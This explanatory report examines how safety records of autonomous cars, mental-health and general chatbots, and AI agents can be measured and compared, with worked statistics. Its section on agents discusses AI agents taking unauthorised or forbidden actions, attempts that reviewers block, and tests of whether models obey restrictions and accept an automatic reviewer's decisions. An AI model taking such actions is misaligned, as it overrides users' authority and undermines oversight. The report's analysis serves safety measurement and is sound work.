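Motorhead attributes part of the recent rise in crashes to city driving. In federal reports for January to September 2026, Tesla driver-assistance crashes with an air bag deployment rose 186% from a year earlier away from highways, to 414, and 160% on highways, to 536. The city share of FSD driving rose from 36% to 42%. If neither crash rate had changed, that shift should have made city crashes grow about 29% more than highway crashes, but they grew only 10% more. Either the highway rate got worse or the city rate improved, although the federal counts also include Tesla's older Autopilot system, which the driving shares don't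 cover.

### Koopman's objections

In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, concludes that the November 2025 report shows nothing useful about FSD's practical safety. Several of his objections concern the baseline. He argues that almost any new car would look good compared with the average American car, which is more than 12 years old. On highways, Tesla reported 8.9 million miles per major collision with FSD and 5 million for manual driving with active safety features, so FSD improved the figure at most 1.8-fold.

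He also doubts that Tesla's count is complete:

- Tesla attributes a crash to FSD only if the software was on within five seconds of impact, while federal rules use 30 seconds. A driver who takes over from FSD ten seconds before a crash moves it into the manual column.
- A violent crash can destroy the equipment that reports it. Koopman knows of several fatal crashes for which Tesla says it never received data.
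- Tesla publishes no separate figures for deaths.

The different time windows are hard for outsiders to test. Motorhead's percentages imply that the federal files held about 351 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with an air bag deployment in the first nine months of 2025. Tesla's dashboard lists 322 major collisions over the same months for FSD on cars with the recent Hardware 4 computer. The federal total should be much larger because it also covers Autopilot, older cars and the longer window. Although Tesla's count includes Canada and Mexico, and restraints other than air bags, the small difference still suggests that the federal files miss some crashes too. NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) opened an audit of Tesla after the agency found numerous crash reports filed several months or more after the crash.

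One of Koopman's arguments is weaker. He contrasts Tesla's finding that crashes are more common off the highway with federal data showing more deaths per mile in rural areas than in urban ones. But rural roads and highways are different categories, and Waymo's study of 50 urban areas also found surface streets more dangerous than freeways. Koopman is right, however, that Tesla did not clearly define its highway category in its public report.

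In its account of its method, Tesla acknowledges that its assumptions may push the US average up or down. It says its main evidence is the comparison with manually driven Teslas, which it calls the most direct and statistically valid. The later dashboard strengthens that case by defining its road classes and publishing the counts behind each rate, but it does not resolve the objections about easier miles, different drivers or crashes that the sensors fail to report. Koopman says a proper comparison might or might not find FSD more dangerous than manual driving.

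### The companies' studies against the RAVE checklist

The RAVE (Retrospective Automated Vehicle Evaluation) checklist covers comparisons between the crash rates of automated driving systems already on the road and a benchmark. Its central idea is alignment, meaning both crash rates should be based on the same outcomes, under conditions as similar as the data allow. According to Waymo, the checklist is on its way to becoming an international standard.

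The checklist also recommends reporting crashes per mile instead of miles per crash. Suppose one system goes 1 million miles between crashes against a benchmark of 750,000, and another goes 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both exceed their benchmarks by 250,000 miles, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile than its benchmark and the second has 50% fewer.

| RAVE recommendation | Waymo's safety hub | Scanlon and colleagues | Tesla's dashboard |
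|---|---|---|---|
| Match places | Yes, by small area | Yes | Only by continent |
| Match road types | Yes, surface streets | Yes, surface streets | Yes, four classes |
| Match operating conditions | Not time of day | Hour and day of the week | No |
| Match the operational design domain | Largely, through places and road types | Largely | No, since drivers choose when to use FSD |
| Report crashes per mile | Yes | Yes | Yes, unlike Tesla's public safety report |

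Waymo's studies do much better against the checklist, but its lead author, Scanlon, also led Waymo's time-of-day study, so meeting it is not an independent endorsement. Outside checks are more reassuring. Waymo publishes its mileage by small area and the federal report number for each crash, so other researchers can recalculate the results, and the IIHS study reached a similar conclusion with its own count.

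Outsiders have much less crash information for FSD. Lambert (2026) found in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla redacts the crash description in 99.9% of its driver-assistance reports. Tesla also withholds the software version and whether the road was within the system's approved operating area. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their descriptions. Electrek, the news site Lambert writes for, has been identifying fatal crashes by matching the place and time in the federal files with local news. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, reported further matches in November.

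The latest federal totals cannot fill the gap. Tesla reported 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, four of them fatal, a total that *Tesla's record month* (Lambert, 2026) describes as a record. Tesla accounts for about 85% of the industry's reports of such crashes. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla owners probably drive more miles with these systems than any other company's customers, and the federal order doesn't require companies to report mileage. More driving could therefore account for both figures.

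### The driver in Tesla's record

Even a perfectly matched comparison would not show how well FSD drives by itself, because its crash rate also depends on the driver:

observed rate = software's rate alone × share of its failures that drivers miss + rate of crashes that drivers cause by intervening

Suppose drivers cause no crashes themselves. Off the highway, the observed rate of 0.34 major collisions per million miles would then fit any of these cases:

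| Share of would-be crashes that drivers prevent | Rate if nobody intervened |
|---|---|
| None | 0.34 |
| Half | 0.68 |
| 90% | 3.4 |
| 99% | 34 |

People driving Teslas manually on the same kinds of road have a rate of 0.75. Unsupervised FSD could therefore be much safer than these drivers or more than 40 times as dangerous, and the crash record can't show which. Waymo's rate of 0.05 needs no such correction for a driver, although its cars can request information from remote staff in confusing situations.

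Supervision also makes trends hard to interpret. If an update halves the software's failures but drivers then pay less attention and miss 10% of failures instead of 5%, the crash rate stays the same and would not show that the software had improved. Tesla's dashboard refers to falling disengagement rates, but drivers also switch FSD off for reasons unrelated to danger, so disengagements cannot replace a count of prevented crashes.

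Tesla argues that FSD shouldn't be judged only by how it executes manoeuvres, because driver monitoring, driver education and the ability to take over all contribute to its safety. As evidence that drivers stay alert, it reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes came within seven seconds after an attention warning. That figure depends on the car's own monitoring system noticing every distracted driver. It may support Tesla's case for the supervised product, but it doesn't show how FSD would perform unsupervised.

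Tesla's European tests come somewhat closer to answering that question, because the company trains its test drivers to intervene as little as possible. The tests covered about 793,000 miles in eight countries with no collisions "due to FSD (Supervised) performance". At the North American rates for manually driven Teslas, the same distance would produce about 0.4 major collisions and 1.2 minor ones, so cars no safer than these would have no collisions about 20% of the time. The evidence is weaker still because European roads are safer and Tesla's count excludes collisions that it does not attribute to the software.

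### Tesla's cars without a driver

Tesla's robotaxis provide the missing data on unsupervised driving, though they run a modified version of FSD. The company began removing safety monitors from the cars on January 22, 2026. According to Motorhead, the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles by the end of September and had 24 reported crashes. Another 19 crashes happened with monitors on board.

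The driverless rate is about 12 crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval of 8 to 18. Tesla earlier recorded 14 crashes in 800,000 miles with monitors, or 17.5 per million miles, so there is no sign that the rate rose when the monitors left. But the driverless cars may have driven in easier conditions. In March, Electrek reported that Tesla had a single unsupervised car, which stayed within a tiny part of the Austin service area.

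Waymo had about 7.4 reported crashes per million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Tesla's rate is higher, even though the 2025 rule change let it leave out some minor contacts that Waymo had to report. This is the most direct comparison available between the two companies, since neither company's cars have a driver and both report under the same federal order. However, the fleets drove in different places, and most of these crashes are too minor to reveal much about injuries. In the first 17 crashes of Tesla's service, which had monitors on board, the average speed was 5.9 mph, according to EVwire.

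Tesla's monthly figures are harder to interpret because the company has not routinely published monthly mileage. There were three driverless crashes a month from May to July, nine in August and six in September. Motorhead interprets this as a decline in safety, but crashes would also have tripled in August if the fleet had driven three times as far at the same crash rate.

Newspaper counts can also mix different kinds of driving. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, covers the first two months of the Cybercab, Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that only four of the eight crashes happened in driverless taxi service, all at about 5 mph or less. The two that caused injuries happened during high-speed tests with a driver on board.

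Redaction is now less of a problem for the robotaxis than for FSD, because Tesla has released the descriptions of its robotaxi crashes. The descriptions show that remote operators were driving in five of the 43 crashes. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox. The five crashes provide little evidence of how the software drives, except that it had needed help. In at least four of them, the car had stopped or could not continue by itself.

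Crash reports also miss dangerous driving that has not yet hurt anyone. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026) describes a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break the speed limit in active school zones. The agency agreed to evaluate it in October, although the file lists no crashes.

Tesla's driverless mileage is still too small to compare injury rates. Motorhead mentions one injury crash among the 24, which is compatible with a rate anywhere from 0.01 to 2.8 per million miles. Waymo's rate of 0.67 falls well within that range. If Tesla's injury rate were twice Waymo's, its cars would have to drive about 15 million driverless miles before the difference was likely to be statistically significant. NHTSA estimates there are 1,000 Tesla robotaxis. If each drove 100 miles a day without a driver, the fleet could cover the remaining 13 million miles in a little over four months.

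## A worked comparison of companion, clinical and general-purpose chatbots

ChatGPT, Character.AI (a companion app) and Therabot (a mental-health chatbot built at Dartmouth College) serve very different users, but any of them may have to respond to someone at risk of suicide or self-harm. Suppose a health agency wants to know which one gives poor responses least often, where a poor response is one that encourages self-harm or fails to discourage it. The published figures aren't enough to tell, but they can be used for some narrower comparisons, mostly between versions of the same model, and for a rough estimate of how many poor responses US users received in 2024 and 2025.

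### Who uses each chatbot

| | ChatGPT | Character.AI | Therabot, in its trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main use | Requests of almost any kind | Personal conversation with invented characters | Treatment of depression, anxiety or eating disorders |
| Ages | 13 and over, with extra protections up to 17 | Adults only for open-ended chats since November 2025 | Adults |
| Users | Over 1 billion a week | 45 million a month in 2025 | 106 people |
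| How people get access | Sign up | Sign up | Answer an advert and pass screening |

The ChatGPT total comes from *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* (2026) by the Youth AI Safety Institute, a branch of the nonprofit Common Sense Media. Few of those users are in crisis at any given time. According to Rijo's *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024* (2026), practical advice makes up 28.1% of requests, writing 21% and coding 4.6%.

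Companion apps attract people who want to talk about themselves. Mengesha and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 52% of US teenagers regularly used AI companions, 12% of them specifically for emotional support. They also note that character platforms tend to validate users' thinking, which could be dangerous if a user is thinking about suicide.

Everyone in the Therabot trial had a mental-health condition or was at high risk of one, and staff stepped in when a conversation raised safety concerns. ChatGPT relies mainly on automated detection. According to OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025), the company may notify parents when its systems and trained reviewers find possible signs of serious self-harm in a teenager's chats.

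### Rebuilding the self-harm estimate

To estimate poor responses across all US chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues started with ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide, took the 18% or so who live in the US, and divided by ChatGPT's share of web traffic to the main AI platforms:

January 2024: 140 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.75 = 34 million weekly users

December 2025: 850 million × 0.18 ÷ 0.63 = 243 million weekly users

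They then assumed that 0.15% of weekly users on every platform, in every week of both years, showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, the rate reported in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). That gives about 51,000 relevant conversations a week at the start of 2024 and 365,000 at the end of 2025.

Finally, they used OpenAI's test results to estimate that the default ChatGPT model responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September after the release of GPT-5, and 8% from October, when OpenAI updated that model.

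The calculation can be repeated month by month by assuming steady growth between the known user totals and a 70% traffic share for ChatGPT in January 2025:

| | Relevant conversations | Share with a poor response | Poor responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.2 million | 60% | 2.5 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.6 million | 60% | 3.3 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.5 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
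| October to December 2025 | 4.4 million | 8% | 0.4 million |
| All of 2025 | 12.5 million | 34% | 4.2 million |

These totals are close to the published 2.4 million poor responses in 4 million conversations for 2024 and 4 million in 12 million for 2025. On the published figures, the rate changed by a factor of:

1.7 ÷ 3 ≈ 0.56

The rate therefore fell by about 44%. The paper reverses the two numbers in this division, printing it as 3 ÷ 1.7 = 0.55, but its conclusion is correct.

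The annual totals do not show that poor responses rose and then fell during 2025. In the monthly reconstruction, they peak at about 650,000 in July and drop to about 130,000 in December, roughly the same as in January 2024. About 80% of the year's poor responses came before GPT-5. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method compares whole periods and cannot detect a rise and fall within one.

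### How much the estimate can bear

The simulation that put 59% of the weight on more exposure with a falling harm rate assumed that each harm total could be off by a factor of 2 and each exposure total by a factor of 1.5. It also treated errors in harm and exposure as independent, although the same user numbers went into both. If the true number of users were twice as high, both totals would double and the rate would stay the same. The rate depends much more on the 60%, 20% and 8% figures, which are the weakest part of the estimate.

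OpenAI warns that error rates on its deliberately difficult test conversations do not represent ordinary use. ABC7 News' *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* reports that ChatGPT fails to direct people to professional help 9% of the time, but that figure is GPT-5's failure rate on the difficult test. OpenAI's definition of failure is also broader than either version of the harm, since it includes any response that does not fully comply with its guidelines. A sympathetic reply that discourages self-harm but breaks another guideline could count as a failure.

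Another result from the same OpenAI publication suggests a much smaller improvement. In difficult conversations about self-harm, clinicians found 52% fewer undesired answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, the older model behind the 60% figure. A fall from 60% to 8% would be a reduction of 87%. If the 8% is correct and the clinicians' 52% applies, GPT-4o's rate was about 17%. There would then be about 0.7 million poor responses in 2024 and 1.8 million in 2025, and the rate would fall only from 17% to 14% between the two years. The clinicians and the automated graders may have judged different conversations, so this calculation tests the estimate's sensitivity and is not a better estimate.

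The 0.15% is also uncertain because people in crisis are a tiny share of users. Suppose the true share is 0.1%. A detector that catches 80% of these users and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else would flag 0.15% of all users, and almost half of those flags would be false alarms. OpenAI says it has to tolerate some false positives to catch enough real cases. Its figure also counts each user once, though some have several relevant conversations in a week.

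### Why the estimate cannot rank products

Mengesha and colleagues assumed that every platform had the same share of users at risk and the same rate of poor responses, so any comparison of two products based on their estimate would find no difference.

Suppose a hypothetical companion app has 10 million weekly users in the US. If ChatGPT's figures for late 2025 applied to it, 15,000 users would be at risk each week and 1,200 of them would get a poor response. But if 1% of the app's users were actually at risk each week and it responded badly to 30% of them, 30,000 would get a poor response, which is 25 times the estimate.

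This error is less serious for the national total, since most users were on ChatGPT. But ChatGPT's share fell over the two years, so mistakes about other platforms affect the total more by the end of the period. If ChatGPT responded badly in 8% of relevant conversations in December 2025 and all other chatbots did so in 40%, the overall rate would be about 20%.

Mengesha and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest analysing teenagers and character platforms separately. As of May 2026, even Google had not said what share of Gemini's users have at-risk conversations. Ranking the chatbots would require each company to count these conversations, using the same definition and a detector of known accuracy, and to give independent reviewers a sample of the responses to grade.

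### Rates that developers have published

OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have each published several figures on suicide and self-harm. Anthropic published its figures in December 2025 in *Protecting the well-being of our users*.

| Figure | What it describes | How the company measured it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | ChatGPT users with explicit signs of suicidal planning in a week | Detection in live use |
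| 65% reduction | Poor ChatGPT responses after the 2025 updates | Estimate from live use, with no starting rate given |
| 9% | Poor responses from the October 2025 version of GPT-5 | Automated grading of over 1,000 difficult conversations |
| 1.4% | Poor responses from Claude Opus 4.5 to single messages with clear risk | Artificial test messages |
| 14% | Poor responses from Claude Opus 4.5 in longer conversations | Test scenarios of varying severity |
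| 9% | Poor responses from Claude Opus 4.5 when it takes over partway through | Real conversations with older Claude models |

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 happen to have the same 9% failure rate in this table, but OpenAI and Anthropic tested them differently. OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to cause failures. Anthropic had Claude continue conversations that an older model had sometimes handled badly, which is hard because Claude treats the older model's replies as its own. Claude's failure rate varies tenfold between Anthropic's tests, so the choice of test could easily affect the rate more than the choice of chatbot does.

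The clinicians who graded responses for OpenAI agreed with each other on only 71% to 77% of them, so two companies could get different scores for identical responses by hiring different experts.

Comparing two models from one company on the same test is more reliable. Claude Opus 4.5 failed less often than its predecessor, Opus 4.1, on all three of Anthropic's tests. The failure rate fell from 2.8% to 1.4% on single messages, from 44% to 14% in longer conversations, and from 64% to 9% when Claude took over a conversation partway through. These are relative reductions of 50% to 86%.

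OpenAI's test results for GPT-5 are also close to its estimate for live use. On the difficult test, the failure rate fell 61%, from 23% for the August version to 9% for the October version, and the company estimates a 65% reduction in live use. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the same two versions on baseline safety tests. Later comparisons may be harder because OpenAI expects its definitions and measuring tools to change.

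None of Anthropic's results describes the whole Claude product. The company tested Claude without its usual standing instructions to see the model's own tendencies. On Claude's website, a separate small model also scans conversations for signs of risk and displays a banner with crisis resources. A user could therefore get a poor reply from Claude and still see a helpline number beside it. Whether that counts as an incident depends on whether the safety record covers the model or the product.

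The best published basis for comparing companies is a study by the research organisation Transluce, published in August 2026. Transluce tested 77 versions of AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and others in more than 50,000 conversations with simulated users in crisis, and assessed 14 kinds of behaviour. Newer models responded much better to users in obvious crisis but sometimes still struggled with role-play and creative writing about suicide.

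That weakness matters for companion apps, where role-play is the main activity. A model could do well on the obvious cases that come up with a general assistant but badly in the fictional conversations that a companion app encourages. An overall score would have to weight the two kinds of conversation according to each product's use.

Because different chatbots have different users, Transluce simulated the users, and it made them realistic with anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic. But most evaluators test models through developer interfaces, which can behave differently from consumer apps. Transluce had special access to study the difference. Its results are therefore good evidence about models doing the same work, but weaker evidence about how often an app's real users get a poor response.

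### What a clinical trial adds

The Therabot trial's organisers describe it as the first clinical trial of a generative AI therapy chatbot. According to *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, a summary by the Dartmouth research centre CTBH, the researchers recruited 210 adults through adverts on Meta's platforms and screened them. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that 106 people used Therabot and their symptoms improved significantly.

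Staff intervened 15 times over safety concerns, such as a participant expressing suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate chatbot responses, such as medical advice. Dividing 13 by 15 would not give a failure rate, because the chatbot may have handled the safety concerns well and given the inappropriate responses in other conversations.

There were about 12 corrections per 100 participants, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 21 if each correction was independent. ChatGPT has no comparable rate, because OpenAI does not have staff correcting every piece of medical advice. An unsupervised chatbot with the same faults would have no corrections on record.

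The participants were also far more likely than ordinary chatbot users to need help. If 106 people showed signs of suicidal planning at ChatGPT's weekly rate of 0.15%, it would take them about 94 weeks to produce 15 cases. The definitions differ, but that alone can't explain such a large gap. A purpose-built chatbot can therefore have more safety events per user than a general one because of whom it treats. Screening out the people at highest risk would lower its rate, but a product released to the public might not screen anyone.

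Fifteen safety events are too few to measure how well a chatbot handles them. Even if Therabot had responded properly every time, its true failure rate could be as high as 18%. To have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference between a chatbot that fails in 8% of such cases and one that fails in 4%, a trial would need about 550 cases for each chatbot. At the Therabot trial's rate of safety events, that means about 3,900 participants per chatbot.

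Other trials are no larger. One exploratory trial randomly assigned 81 adults to a generative mental-health chatbot and 79 to a rule-based version for two weeks. Its design is better suited to comparing products, since both groups came from the same population and used their chatbot under the same conditions. But at ChatGPT's average risk, the expected number of relevant cases among 81 people in two weeks is only about 0.25.

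Staff who step in may prevent harm that the chatbot would have caused by itself, much as an attentive driver may prevent a crash in a Tesla. The trial's outcome therefore can't be attributed to the software alone.

### What age limits do to a record

Removing teenagers can improve a chatbot's record without any change to the software. Suppose teenagers account for 40% of a companion app's user-weeks and get poor responses five times as often as adults. If the app shuts them all out, its overall rate of poor responses falls by 62%, even though the rate for adults hasn't changed. A comparison of Character.AI before and after its 2025 restriction on teenagers would therefore need separate rates for adults.

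Age also complicates a comparison of Claude with ChatGPT. Anthropic requires Claude's users to confirm that they are 18 or over, looks for users who mention being younger, and disables accounts it confirms belong to minors. OpenAI allows teenagers to use ChatGPT but gives them a different version. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), the company automatically applies extra protections if users say they are 13 to 17 or its system estimates that they are under 18.

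Neither system can detect everyone who gives a false age. The Youth AI Safety Institute registered test accounts as adults and used them over many days. None switched to the teenage version, even when the testers said they were 13 and ChatGPT acknowledged it. Incidents involving teenagers who register as adults would be counted in the adult record.

This can make protections for teenagers look better than they are. Suppose a chatbot has these users in one week:

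| | Users | Poor responses | Rate per million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 100 million | 1,000 | 10 |
| Teenagers who give their real age | 7 million | 140 | 20 |
| Teenagers registered as adults | 3 million | 360 | 120 |

The company's records would show a rate of 20 for teenagers instead of the true 50, and 13.2 for adults instead of 10. The error is this large because the teenagers who lied about their age were at much higher risk, which is plausible if they wanted to avoid the restrictions. OpenAI estimates age from conversation topics and hours of activity, so its system may also miss some kinds of teenagers more often than others.

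The Youth AI Safety Institute's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* lists the data an outsider would need to estimate this error. OpenAI has not published how well it detects teenagers who give a false age or use ChatGPT without logging in, how many families have linked their accounts, or how often the system fails to send an alert when it should.

The institute's own tests give some evidence about protections and alerts. It ran more than 4,000 prompts, using the same ones before and after OpenAI launched the teenage version in August 2026. After the launch, ChatGPT missed more than a quarter of the crisis referrals that the testers thought it should have made. Some protections worked, such as refusing explicit sexual role-play, but others had become worse. Because the testers used the same prompts and kinds of account each time, differences in how people use ChatGPT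 can't explain the results, but any other changes to ChatGPT during those weeks could have affected them.

Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) reports that the parental alerts rarely worked in the tests. OpenAI disputes the finding. It says that linking a parent's account can take several hours to take effect, and that most of the testing may have finished before then, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026). Common Sense Media replied that some of the accounts had been linked for long enough, and none of those produced a timely alert. The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations.

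Even if OpenAI is right about the delay, parental alerts would be a poor way to count incidents. Alerts that depend on a long history would miss a teenager whose first conversation is about suicide. They would also miss every teenager whose account isn't linked to a parent's.

Average usage figures can hide the teenagers most at risk. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of teenage users spend more than three hours on it at a stretch. On a service with 10 million teenage users, that could still be nearly 200,000 people. If the danger comes mainly from long conversations, as several of the reported suicides suggest, the safety record should list these users separately.

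### Agents that use websites and write code

AI agents carry out tasks such as changing a program or filling in a form on a website, so they can cause harm through what they do as well as what they write. The equivalent of a chatbot's poor response is an unintended action, one that the user did not authorise or that breaks a restriction. The natural units of exposure are tasks and actions.

A customer who wants a job done needs the rate per task, while an engineer looking for faults may prefer the rate per action. If each action has the same independent chance p of going wrong, the two are connected by:

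chance of at least one unintended action in a task = 1 − (1 − p)^(number of actions)

If an agent takes one unintended action in every 10,000, a task of 20 actions has a 0.2% chance of including one, and a task of 500 actions has about a 4.9% chance. An agent that handles long projects can therefore have a much higher rate of incidents per task than one limited to small corrections, even if both are equally reliable at each step. In practice the steps are not independent, because an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may repeat the mistake until someone stops it.

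This problem grows as agents improve. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that the length of tasks agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If the number of actions grew at the same pace, a typical task would go from 20 actions to 160 in a year, and the chance that it includes an unintended action would rise from 0.2% to 1.6%, even if reliability per action stayed the same. A fair comparison between two years would use tasks of similar length.

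Actions also differ greatly in the damage they can do. Reading a web page is usually harmless, while deleting a database or sending a payment may be impossible to undo. An agent that can only read could perform millions of actions without a serious incident, but its record would be weak evidence about the safety of an agent that can also write. Separate incident rates for reading, reversible changes and irreversible changes would show this difference. The best denominator for the rate of broken restrictions is the number of times an agent encounters a restriction, since an agent that never encounters one cannot break it.

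Analysts also need to decide whether to count actions that a safeguard blocks. Suppose one agent attempts 40 forbidden actions in 10,000 tasks and a reviewer stops 38 of them, while another attempts 10 in the same number of tasks with no reviewer. The first product lets through fewer forbidden actions, 2 compared with 10, but the second model behaves better because it attempts fewer. Companies should publish counts of both attempted and completed actions, and explain how they detect them.

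The published rates do not yet support that kind of comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) reports safety tests of whether two models obey restrictions, respect warnings and accept the decisions of an automatic reviewer. The results depend on how often the designers include situations that encourage misbehavior. Rates from live use can be much lower. Williams and colleagues observed 35.2 browser misuses per 100,000 ChatGPT replies. Those replies include ones from conversations in which the model had no reason to use a browser. The figure cannot be converted to a rate per task or per action without the number of tasks or actions.

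## Whether a narrow deployment is evidence about a broad one

An insurer's chatbot has answered a million questions from policyholders, with 10 harmful answers per 100,000. Its maker now wants to offer it to the general public and promises a rate below 20. About 85% of the public's questions would resemble those in the record, and the other 15% would be new. The rate in the target use then has two parts:

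target rate = w × rate inside + (1 − w) × rate outside

Here w is the overlap, the share of the target use in which the existing deployment has real exposure. The covered part contributes 0.85 × 10 = 8.5, which leaves 11.5 for the rest. The promise holds only if the rate outside the overlap is below 11.5 ÷ 0.15, or about 77 per 100,000.

Another ten million questions from policyholders would not show whether the chatbot meets the limit on the outside rate. That limit would still be 77 if the questions fixed the inside rate at exactly 10, and it would rise only to 133 if the inside rate turned out to be zero. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* separates two kinds of doubt in assessing software. More failure-free tests reduce doubt about how extensive the evidence is, but more tests of the same kind don't reduce doubt about assumptions, such as whether the tests represent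 real operation.

A much smaller amount of data from outside the narrow scope would help far more. If the system answered about 3,900 of the new questions and none of the answers were harmful, the rule of three would put its rate of harmful answers outside that scope below 77 per 100,000 with 95% confidence.

The limit also depends on w, which is an estimate. If the overlap were 70%, the outside rate would have to be below 43.

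### Reweighting the covered part

For the covered 85%, an analyst can reweight the record's stratum rates to the public's mix of questions. This works under three conditions:

- Overlap: the record has real exposure in every stratum.
- Stable rates: the harm rate within each stratum is the same in the old use and the new one.
- An unchanged system: the model, its instructions, its tools and any human help stay the same.

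An analyst can check the first condition by counting and the third by asking the maker. The second is harder to check because the analyst has to know what causes the harm. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when the result of an experiment in one population carries over to another, a property they call transportability. In their first example, a randomised trial in Los Angeles estimates a treatment's effect in each age group, and researchers want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. If the effect at a given age is the same in both cities, they can estimate New York's overall effect by averaging the Los Angeles results for each age group, weighted by New York's mix of ages.

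The paper contributes rules for when to trust that calculation. Suppose the trial had recorded language proficiency instead of age, and proficiency differed between the cities. If it differed because New Yorkers were older, the effect in New York could differ too. But the Los Angeles result would apply without adjustment if New Yorkers were the same age and had learned the language earlier. Because nobody measured age, the data would look the same in both cases.

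The insurer's chatbot could raise the same problem with time of day. Say it gives 50 harmful answers per 100,000 conversations with teenagers and 10 per 100,000 with adults, but the maker knows only the time of each conversation, not the user's age. In the record, teenagers hold 20% of night-time conversations and 5% of daytime ones, so the rates are 18 at night and 12 by day. Night-time use is 10% of the record, which makes the overall rate 12.6, but it would be 30% of the public's use. Reweighting for time of day gives 13.8. If teenagers hold 60% of the public's night-time conversations and still 5% of daytime ones, the true rate is 18.6. If the public has the same mix of ages as the policyholders but stays up later, the true rate is still 12.6.

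Pearl and Bareinboim represent such knowledge in a "selection diagram", a map of causes and effects with a marker on each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving a marker off is an assumption that the mechanism is the same. Reweighting by a set of measured background variables is valid if, once those variables are fixed, the marked differences have no remaining route to the outcome. Applied to a chatbot, their results look roughly like this:

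| Difference in the new use | Example | Can an analyst correct for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the product | New users switch it on more readily | No correction needed, if the original estimate came from a randomised trial |
| A measured trait | More teenagers, with ages known | Yes, by reweighting |
| A proxy for an unmeasured trait | More use at night | Only by knowing why night-time use differs |
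| How people respond to the product | Longer conversations | Often, with data on that response from the new use |
| An unmeasured cause of harm | Users more likely to act on bad advice | No |

An analyst who can't rule out a difference in any mechanism has to mark every mechanism as possibly different, and then no finding from the narrow deployment carries over to the broad one. Pearl and Bareinboim also assume plentiful, accurate data. They leave out sampling error and mistakes in the diagram, which are both serious problems when incidents are rare.

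Even under good conditions, the analyst needs to know the mix of uses in the new deployment before anyone has observed it. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes modelling a system's operational design domain as a probability distribution over classes of situation and reweighting existing test results to match that distribution. But the modelled probabilities may be wrong, and a small error in the probability of a rare class can matter a great deal.

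### The worst case for a changed mix

Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculated how much it can matter. They had in mind the computers that shut down a nuclear reactor in an emergency. Engineers test these on simulated emergencies of several classes, and real emergencies may arrive in different proportions. If all the tests succeed, the highest failure rate still compatible with them is approximately:

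upper bound = largest value of (class's share of new use ÷ clean tests in that class) × ln(1 ÷ α)

Here α is 1 minus the confidence level, so at 95% confidence the last term is about 3. The formula assumes the worst case, in which all the remaining risk is in the class with the fewest tests relative to its share of the new use.

In a simplified case, a chatbot has completed 10,000 tasks without a serious failure. Of these, 9,900 were routine claims and 100 were disputes.

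| New use | 95% upper bound per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|
| Same mix, 1% disputes | 30 |
| 10% disputes | 300 |
| 10% disputes, after 900 extra clean tests on disputes | 30 |
| 10% tasks of a kind never tested | About 10,000 |

Handling 100 disputes without a failure is compatible with a failure rate on disputes as high as 3%. If disputes become 10% of the work, failures on them could affect up to 0.3% of all tasks, or 300 per 100,000. If a kind of task has not been tested, the data can't rule out that the system fails at it every time, so all tasks of that kind in the new use count as possible failures.

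In the third row, testing the chatbot on 900 more disputes restores the original bound. Collecting that many disputes from the old mix would take another 90,000 tasks.

Bishop and Povyakalo's example has 3,000 tests in five classes, with only 6 tests in the rarest. Moving 10 percentage points of use into that class raises the bound on the failure rate from 1 in 1,000 to 51 in 1,000 by the simple formula, or 40 in 1,000 by exact calculation. Another 300 tests on that class would lower the bound to about 2 in 1,000. Ehrenberger's earlier formula gives a bound of only 2 in 1,000 for the shifted mix without any extra tests, so an assessor who used it would be far too optimistic.

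The method works only if the tests are independent, the assessor detects every failure, and no failures have occurred. So it doesn't apply directly to the chatbot with 10 harmful answers per 100,000, though it could apply to a more severe kind of harm that has never happened. It also assumes that a dispute in the new use is as likely to go wrong as a dispute in the old one. Its result is a worst case, so a bound of 300 doesn't mean anyone should expect 300.

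### "Proven in use"

IEC 61508, the main international functional-safety standard, covers equipment whose failure could hurt people. It allows engineers to accept a component as "proven in use" based on a good history. The component must have a clearly restricted function, the history must concern the specific configuration, and the earlier conditions of use must be the same as the new ones or sufficiently close. Where the conditions differ, the engineers have to analyse and test the differences.

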